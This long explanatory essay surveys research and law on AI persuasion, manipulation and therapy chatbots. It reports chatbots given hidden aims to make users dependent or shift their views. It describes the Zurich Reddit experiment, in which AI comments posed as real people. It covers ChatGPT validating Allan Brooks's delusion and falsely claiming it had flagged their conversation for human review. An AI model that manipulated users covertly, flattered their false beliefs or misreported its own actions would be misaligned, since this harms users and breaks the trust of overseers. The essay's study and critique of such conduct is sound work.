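A company is more likely to use a chatbot to win customers than to promote utilitarianism. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) studied chatbots with hidden aims, including commercial ones. Its 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each chose an everyday question on a subject such as money, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some of the chatbots had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user emotionally dependent, extracting personal data or encouraging spending. Others had a hidden benevolent aim, such as encouraging people to seek support from friends or pointing out cheaper options. A third group had no hidden aim.

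The harmful chatbots moved people's beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction on a scale from 0 to 100, while the benevolent ones had no detectable effect. Giving the chatbot information about the user's personality, values and circumstances made no clear difference, so this kind of influence may not require a detailed profile of the target.

The researchers write that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but their result does not show that harmful aims are inherently more persuasive. They acknowledge that people may already have agreed with much of what the benevolent chatbots promoted, which left little room for their views to shift. A fairer test would use beliefs of both kinds that participants initially rate near the middle of the scale, as the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories did.

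A follow-up tested how much the influence depended on being hidden. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw on-screen labels that identified the chatbot's manipulative tactics as it used them and explained its aim. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less than those of people who saw no labels. In an earlier pilot, one participant said the labels had clarified a feeling that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

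Debunking dialogues worked nearly as well when researchers announced their purpose, whereas this chatbot lost influence when labels appeared beside its messages. That contrast is a good reason to call its influence manipulation. But the comparison is inexact because the labels also warned people that the chatbot's tactics could harm them, and a similar warning would probably reduce an honest adviser's influence somewhat too.

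### AI against expert persuaders

AI can strongly influence people's views without hidden aims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The humans argued by text message for British policy proposals and could win up to £1,000. The debaters had chosen the proposals and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

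| Persuader | Shift in views, in points, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 14 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost unless the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. AI also raised more money than human canvassers. People who had talked to the AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

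The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

The AI offered reasons and evidence, but it is doubtful whether this was rational persuasion. In a typical 14-minute conversation, it made more than two claims a minute, which is faster than anyone can check them. Overwhelming someone with accurate facts is not lying, but it leaves them little chance to think of a reply.

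When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no lasting advantage for the AI in a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These participants had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Ordinary users choose their own topics, and a chatbot that changes the subject to politics attracts attention. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and people quickly noticed.

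Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot did not try to persuade them. For the next eight, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, when the subject fitted naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot too, and after the eight weeks had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

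The researchers estimated how each approach would change votes on a $1,500 monthly payment. Eight weeks of covert influence shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was within the margin of error. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open effect.

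One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the covert group, and 40 per cent of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to the site. However, people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets seems to influence people much less than a conversation about the policy itself.

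The gap between 1 and 21 points probably overstates the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards and cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later. If that effect faded like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, much of it would be gone within months.

The results weaken the common fear that a company could quietly change the politics of millions of people through remarks they barely notice. They are less reassuring about subjects that users want to discuss. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with chatbots, some of which had secretly been told to present it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the main experiment, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later. The chatbots with hidden incentives had the same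 advantage, because users had come to them for advice on the subject they were meant to influence.

Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election, and users can't be relied on to notice that a chatbot is influencing them. People in the covert group agreed slightly more than others that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and used it about as often, although they were slightly less keen to recommend it. Outside auditors have a better chance of noticing, because they can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and see whether its answers start to lean one way.

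### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Velez and colleagues told participants beforehand that they might encounter persuasive material, but researchers at the University of Zurich gave no such warning. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators only after finishing.

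Some of the AI accounts claimed personal experience to support their arguments. One posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

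The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable, and that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be before malicious people used it. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers' draft reported that AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, but they decided not to publish it.

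By asking strangers to change their minds, the users had agreed to some persuasion. But the forum's rules entitled them to assume that the strangers were people, and a survivor's testimony is evidence only if the survivor exists. David Molko had likewise agreed to have dinner with his recruiters, but they hid their church from him. Some users publicly credited the AI's comments with changing their views, as the forum allows. This was not retrospective consent to the experiment, because they did not know about it.

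The researchers' defence resembles the necessity argument that deprogrammers made in court. The defence was always doubtful, because public curiosity about AI persuasion is not an emergency. Velez and colleagues have since weakened it further by running a long field experiment with people who had agreed to take part. Agreeing may have put their participants more on guard, but researchers normally accept that drawback in order to get consent.

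### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Politics seldom comes up in ordinary chatbot use, but people often ask chatbots for moral judgments about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. The researchers count a value judgment as distorted when it is not authentic to the person's own values, a standard that depends on the disputed idea of authentic values.

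Transcripts rarely reveal a user's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI. They rated it moderate if, for example, a user regularly relied on the AI to decide what was right or wrong, and severe if the user did this systematically, with statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 conversations. These figures are approximate because another Claude model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The risk was higher for personal subjects, with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships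 and lifestyle rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion.

In the conversations that raised concern about values, users typically asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong". After hearing only one side, the AI called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users whether to leave them. It seldom asked what users wanted from a relationship, and users seldom pushed back. Unlike the covert experiments, these conversations may have involved no hidden aim, but an AI that tries to please users can still end up deciding moral questions for them.

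Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A developer that trained its models to win approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to influence anyone's values.

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a value judgment had demonstrably become distorted. But they could recognise this only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation. They would therefore have missed people who regretted the advice later, and anyone whose values had changed so much that they were glad of the result.

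## AI therapy and the legal line between treatment and manipulation, 2024–2026

Some people who ask chatbots about their relationships are in distress and use the chatbot as a therapist. Human therapists change beliefs deliberately, and few people call that manipulation. A developer whose AI is meant to change how someone thinks might therefore defend it as therapy.

Five features of ordinary practice make belief change therapeutic. The patient has a recognised condition, such as depression, rather than just an unpopular opinion. Patient and therapist share an aim, usually relief from distress, and the therapist pursues it with tested methods. The therapist owes the patient a duty of care, and can be sued or lose their licence for neglecting it. Finally, the patient consents, knowing roughly what the treatment involves.

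Ted Patrick's captives had none of these protections. Ewen Cameron's patients had recognised conditions and wanted to get better, but he used an untested method on them without telling them what it was. Requiring a recognised condition is a weak safeguard by itself, since psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder. When the profession is wrong, requiring consent at least lets patients refuse treatment they don't think they need.

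### How cognitive therapy examines a belief

Many therapy chatbots imitate cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* describes CBT as a structured dialogue in which a therapist helps a patient recognise, challenge and change harmful patterns of thought.

Suppose a depressed man messages a friend, gets no reply and concludes that his friends can't stand him. His therapist asks him to write down what happened, what he thought, how he felt and how strongly he believes the thought, perhaps 90 out of 100. Together they list the evidence for and against it. He may remember that the friend phoned last week, or that he often forgets to answer messages himself. They agree on a small test, such as inviting the friend for coffee, and afterwards he rates the belief again.

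Researchers who run a debunking dialogue decide in advance which side the model will argue, but the therapist does not know whether the man's friend is avoiding him. If the friend is, the therapist has to help the man cope with a true belief. The man also brought the thought to therapy because it was hurting him, while someone who believes a conspiracy theory may be content with it.

### Trials of AI therapy

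*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reported the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Developers at Dartmouth College had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on therapy dialogues selected by experts. The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

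Depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 27, according to the National Elf Service's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Researchers usually count a fall of 5 points as clinically meaningful. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a human therapist.

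Staff checked Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Staff therefore took on the duty of care, and the trial does not show how safe Therabot would be without them.

A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while the Therabot group had daily prompts and something to talk to. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, a study in Israel by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, added face-to-face group therapy as a stronger comparison. It randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to an AI platform, group therapy or a waiting list for twelve weeks. On a scale from 0 to 21, anxiety scores improved by about 2.2 points more with the AI than in either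 of the other groups.

The average scores make this less impressive. They appear in Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which seems to describe the same trial, although it counts 977 students. Anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 in the AI group and rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in both the group therapy and waiting-list groups, so more than half of the AI's advantage came from the other students getting worse. The trial ran from April to October 2025, a period that included Israel's war with Iran. The chatbot, which students could use at any hour, may have protected them from some of the strain. But group therapy was a weak comparison, because it did no better than a waiting list for anxiety.

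In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with the questionnaires. The two chatbots did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference.

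*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reported the least encouraging result. Researchers in London offered an app called Wysa to some patients waiting for therapy on Britain's National Health Service. Only 76 people entered the trial and 30 of them dropped out, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

| Chatbot | Comparison | Extra improvement in depression score, in points |
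|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 3.5 |
| Israeli platform | Waiting list | 1.9–2.0 |
| Israeli platform | Group therapy | 0.7 (not significant) |
| Solution-focused chatbot | ChatGPT | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Wysa | Waiting for therapy | About 0 |

Reviews that combine many trials also find small benefits. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a review of 20 trials. Generative AI reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect that could be due to chance under a stricter calculation. The effect on anxiety was smaller and not statistically significant. The reviewers judged 14 of the trials to be at high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* also reports a benefit for depression but none for anxiety.

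*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reviewed studies of university students and found that chatbots beat inactive comparisons by about 0.4 standard deviations. It found no reliable advantage over other conversational programs, though only two comparisons tested this. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes another recent trial, in which a year's access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers.

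Studies without a comparison group can make a chatbot look much more effective. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI. Depression fell by an average of 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, but the researchers classed 57 per cent of users as not responding. Some people improve without treatment, as some on Therabot's waiting list did, so the average fall is weak evidence of the chatbot's effect.

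Chatbots can probably relieve depression a little, at least for some people with mild or moderate symptoms. It is less certain that the therapeutic method matters, because ChatGPT did about as well as a chatbot designed for therapy. Israeli researchers think AI is best suited to early help or to supporting other treatment, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*.

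### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it, and that others in their culture do not share. Because the definition excludes shared beliefs, psychiatrists generally do not diagnose people as deluded for accepting the doctrines of an unusual religion. Delusions are the hard case for AI therapy because patients do not think their beliefs are false and so have no wish to change them. Their illness may also have reduced their capacity to consent. In some recent cases, a chatbot had helped the delusion develop.

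Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks, the conversation escalated to a supposed mathematical discovery that would threaten internet security. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. He repeatedly asked whether any of it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him that it was.

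The New York Times, which first told his story, reported that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, led Brooks to stop believing in his discovery. He described it to Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly not real. He then confronted ChatGPT, which eventually agreed that the discovery was an illusion.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to tell OpenAI what had happened, ChatGPT claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote about the psychological harm he had suffered to the company's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

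Gemini's success does not show that a chatbot can treat psychosis. Brooks kept seeking a second opinion and accepted one when he got it, which people with fixed delusions usually do not do. He had also asked for the challenge, so consent was not an issue. Gemini may have helped mainly because it had not been part of the earlier conversation. When the Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the ChatGPT transcript to continue, both went along with the fantasy.

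### Whether a chatbot can safely challenge a delusion

Clinicians try to take a patient's fear seriously without agreeing with the belief behind it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls this "non-collusive empathy". Psychiatrists question the belief only cautiously, because a direct attack can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship. A patient who is certain that neighbours are spying on him may still want to sleep better or feel less afraid. He and the therapist can agree on that aim before they discuss the neighbours.

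Chatbots have often failed even to avoid agreeing with users' delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) studied real conversations involving delusions, many of them about a chatbot being sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29 per cent of their messages, and the users did so in 15 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the conversations much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This suggests that the chatbots strengthened the delusions as well as repeating them, although patterns in transcripts cannot prove it.

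Aquilina and colleagues ran a more controlled test with simulated users. They based 30 characters on 40 real cases. Each character became more distressed over a 16-turn conversation and eventually expressed thoughts of harm. Each had two versions, one who was only distressed and one whose distress was part of a delusion. They compared six models across 4,200 conversations.

All six models recognised distress about equally well in both versions, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct a deluded user to help. With their ordinary instructions, the three smallest open models confirmed the delusion to some degree in 53 to 61 per cent of their replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5 per cent. Telling the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem. Having them check for a delusion and then decide how to respond helped, but the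 most vulnerable models were also unreliable at spotting one.

Newer models' responses can be ambiguous even when they disagree with a user. An evaluator quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often began with a sentence that seemed to validate them. A deluded user may remember only that first sentence.

These studies measured what chatbots wrote, and none tested whether a patient's delusion became weaker. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on "AI psychosis", of which six were conceptual and the seventh used simulated users. The best models now usually avoid endorsing delusions in simulations, but no one knows whether any model can safely argue a patient out of one. The success of debunking dialogues is weak evidence that they can, because most people who believe conspiracy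 theories are not psychotic. For now, it seems safer for a chatbot to withhold agreement, ask about sleep and safety, and encourage the person to contact someone who can help.

### The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act contains a general rule against manipulation by AI, Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the rule, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. A system breaks the rule only if it meets every one of these conditions:

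1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Material distortion.** The technique aims to change people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect.
3. **Impaired decision.** It appreciably reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have.
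4. **Significant harm.** The decision seriously harms that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.
5. **Causal link.** The technique plausibly causes the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour plausibly leads to the harm.

The Commission lists four conditions and groups the second and third. It discusses the causal link separately, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts that link as an additional condition.

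The ban can apply even when nobody intended the manipulation or the harm. A model might learn to manipulate because its training rewarded it for pleasing people. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them to exercise dangerously. The ban would cover this chatbot if the provider had not taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that gets facts wrong by accident is usually outside the ban if the company has warned users and added safeguards, but this exception is weaker in sensitive areas such as health.

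To make an informed decision, a person needs to know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might be affecting their behaviour. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Providers are not responsible for harm from outside causes they could not reasonably foresee, such as a crisis elsewhere in the user's life.

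A commercial version of the Hong Kong chatbot, which secretly pushed people's moral judgments, would probably meet the first condition. But changing people's beliefs would not break the rule unless they then made decisions that seriously harmed someone. A case like Brooks's would come much closer to breaking it, since ChatGPT misled him for weeks and he reported severe psychological effects. The dispute would probably be over whether the chatbot's behaviour was incidental and what precautions OpenAI had taken.

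### Lawful persuasion, treatment and proxy consent

The ban does not cover what the Commission calls "lawful persuasion". A persuasive AI system may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it should be open about its objectives, provide accurate and relevant information, and help people evaluate that information and choose freely. Consent can also matter. For example, the Commission would allow a language course that used subliminal techniques if students knew about them and freely agreed.

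Many experiments on AI persuasion fall between lawful persuasion and the ban. A debunking dialogue that conceals its purpose lacks the openness of lawful persuasion, but it is unlikely to cause the significant harm that the ban requires. The Commission also writes that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. This distinction is a poor guide to well-meant influence, since deprogrammers believed they were serving their captives' interests.

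Under *Recital 29* of the EU AI Act, the ban on manipulation should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as "explicit consent of the individuals or their legal representatives". Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret an EU law. The European Commission's guidelines apply this exception to subliminal techniques used to treat mental illness.

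The exemption therefore allows proxy consent. This is reasonable for a small child or for an adult who cannot understand the treatment. But the recital does not specify when a representative may decide or what happens if the patient objects, so both depend on national law and medical standards. The parents in *Katz*, who wanted to make this kind of decision for their adult children, would have struggled to use the exemption without a medical diagnosis. This protection would be much weaker in a country whose courts appointed guardians too readily or whose doctors treated unwelcome beliefs as illnesses.

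Manipulation meant to benefit users can also fall outside the ban without their consent. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users away from bad habits such as smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. In this example, it does not require users to agree to the techniques or even know about them.

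This result fits the wording of Article 5, which bans only manipulation that is likely to do significant harm. It fits less well with the Commission's view that hidden techniques undermine autonomy, since a smoker may want to quit and still object to secret messages. Laws on consumer protection, personal data and medical care might give the smoker a remedy. The AI Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not what they are meant to achieve.

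### American state laws on AI therapy

American states have mostly regulated who or what may provide therapy. Illinois passed one of the strictest laws in August 2025. It bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public and allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. These professionals may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make therapeutic decisions or write treatment plans that no professional reviews. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

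Nevada also restricted AI therapy in 2025 and forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah, by contrast, lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires them to tell users that the chatbot is not human, and limits advertising and the sale of users' health information. A California law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts.

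The Illinois law protects people from products like an unsupervised Therabot, but it may do little about the general-purpose chatbots that many people use instead. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a therapist, but ChatGPT performed about as well as one in Kuta and colleagues' trial, and it also misled Brooks.

Illinois has a stronger case than Colorado had in *Chiles v. Salazar*, because its law applies whatever the chatbot advises. Illinois can also argue that it is regulating qualifications, the traditional purpose of licensing. But the law restricts conversations because of their therapeutic content, and it allows religious counsellors to have similar ones. A court could decide that Illinois needs a strong justification for this.

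The most sympathetic challenger might be a licensed therapist who wanted to offer Therabot to willing adult clients and monitor it. The trial would help the therapist show that a complete ban goes too far. Illinois could cite the 28 times staff had to step in, but those interventions are better evidence for requiring supervision than for banning a supervised chatbot.

Utah's disclosure rule and Nevada's ban on false claims are probably safer from legal challenge. American courts generally let states require companies to disclose plain facts about what they sell, and states may prohibit misleading advertising. These rules help users give informed consent without regulating what a chatbot may tell them. Nevada's restrictions on providing AI therapy are open to much the same challenge as Illinois's.

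### Developers' own rules

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, and it uses the document in training them. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be unwilling to disclose how it is influencing someone, or would expect the person to be upset on finding out, Anthropic treats that as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude may customise it but may not have it manipulate users against their own interests.

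The warning sign is useful because a developer can check for it before a conversation. Anthropic also considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. This standard shares a weakness with retrospective consent, since months of talking to Claude might affect what a person endorses.

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance on users who show signs of delusions or mania. OpenAI wants models to acknowledge these users' feelings without reinforcing false ideas, much as clinicians do.

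Neither document guarantees that a model will behave this way. In February 2025, the Model Spec told models not to flatter users, but three months later ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had made a great discovery. Claude Opus 4.6, released after the constitution, still promoted conspiracy theories when researchers instructed it to.

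## How to tell persuasion, therapy and manipulation apart in a given case

The EU's ban and the developers' own rules all forbid some kind of manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The definition affects whether a developer can prevent it with a clear label. A label is enough if manipulation is influence that people don't notice, but not if it is a kind of pressure or a lack of concern for good reasons.

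The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in 2026, begins with an example. Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to convince her with reasons and will not use force, but he could exaggerate the benefits of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment or threaten to sulk. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, so a good definition of manipulation should cover them but not honest advice.

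### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits the Hong Kong chatbot that secretly pushed people's moral judgments. It also explains what is wrong with such a chatbot, because people who don't know that someone wants to change their mind cannot allow for that when they decide.

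The counterexamples are tactics that everyone can see. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh baking. Buyers may know what the agent is doing and still feel drawn to the house. Susser and his co-authors would answer that people who see the pressure and give in have either acted on a bad reason or been unable to resist, which is coercion, and that neither case is manipulation. Their definition then excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

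It is also unclear what a manipulator has to hide: their aim, the psychological mechanism or the fact that a machine wrote the message. Klenk also objects on moral grounds. If manipulation ends as soon as the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to be more alert, when it might be better to regulate the manipulators.

Whether an influence bypasses reason is a common but unreliable test for manipulation. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink would be a clear case, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But Irving's tactics do not bypass Tonya's reason completely, since even a guilt trip gives her something to think about. Father Luca reasoned constantly in his Chinese prison about which confession his captors wanted. If every influence other than argument counts as bypassing reason, the test covers too much, including photographs of diseased lungs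 on cigarette packets and a smart suit at a job interview. Klenk points out that people also accept a trusted friend's word without reasoning it through.

Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. A chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory using only true facts also counts as manipulative on this account, because it draws attention to the wrong facts.

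Nagging is a problem for this account too, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have no false belief and no unsuitable emotion. In 2020 Noggle widened the account, mainly to cover pressure, so that manipulation means trying to cause any kind of mistake. He now argues that pressure works by leading people to act against their better judgment. Sometimes it does, but a tired parent may sensibly judge that a quiet evening is worth the price of the phone.

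Philosophers also disagree about whose standard determines whether a belief or emotion is faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, a person manipulates someone only if he thinks the belief or emotion he is trying to produce is faulty. A deprogrammer who argued honestly for what he believed would then not be manipulating anyone, even if he was wrong about the group. Others use an objective standard. A court that adopted it would have to decide who was right about the religion, which the judges in *Katz* refused to do.

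Klenk argues that manipulation is indifferent to reasons. A manipulator wants a particular effect and chooses a method for some purpose other than showing the person good reasons. This account suits AI because it doesn't require anyone to intend a trick. Suppose a company's software tests thousands of versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells most. That version may be misleading even though nobody planned it. Klenk would call it manipulative because its function is to sell, whether or not the customer has good reasons to buy.

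This account is too broad because it also fits many harmless influences. A nurse who speaks softly to a frightened patient chooses that tone because it works, though the tone reveals no reasons. Klenk acknowledges a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would make the definition useless for telling good systems from bad ones. He suggests comparing what a system told a user with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Researchers could try this by instructing the same model first to persuade the user, then separately to help the user weigh the evidence. A large difference between the answers would be a warning sign.

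Some writers combine the accounts and count any one of trickery, pressure or bypassing reason as manipulation. The combined definition covers more of Irving's tactics, but it also produces every false alarm that the separate accounts produce. Others doubt that any definition will work. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, but accept that there may be no clear line between manipulation and rational persuasion when someone selects facts to support a case.

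Researchers who test AI models still need a working definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls persuasion rational only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny, and manipulative when it deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. This definition runs into the difficulty Klenk wanted to avoid, because it is disputed whether a model does anything deliberately.

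### Whether good intentions or results can excuse it

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. In another version of the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving is an interrogator who tricks her into revealing where it is. A common view is that there is always some reason against manipulating people, but that a stronger reason can outweigh it. On this view, good results can justify manipulation, but only if no honest method would achieve them. Someone who hasn't tried an open conversation therefore can't defend a secret method by pointing to its good results.

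Manipulation is easiest to excuse when it supports a decision the person has already made. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Even then, helping her honestly would have been better. Deprogrammers had a much weaker excuse, because most of their captives had not decided to leave their groups.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo puts more weight on how the influence works. He argues that a manipulator uses another person's reasoning for the manipulator's own ends. Even if the end is the other person's happiness, the manipulator is imposing it on someone who should be free to choose. This explains why the parents' love in *Katz* did not settle anything.

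However, someone who considers only the procedure will miss some serious wrongs. Suppose a man sincerely persuades a diabetic friend to stop taking insulin, hiding nothing and using arguments the friend is free to reject. The friend may still die. A fair procedure makes errors easier to discover but doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued that the law protects bodies systematically but minds only in fragments, and proposed a right to mental self-determination. According to Douglas and Forsberg (2021), this would include "freedom from mental manipulations" and from severe interference by the state or other people. The model is the right to bodily integrity, under which a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would help. Similarly, good results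 would usually not justify violating a person's right over their own mind.

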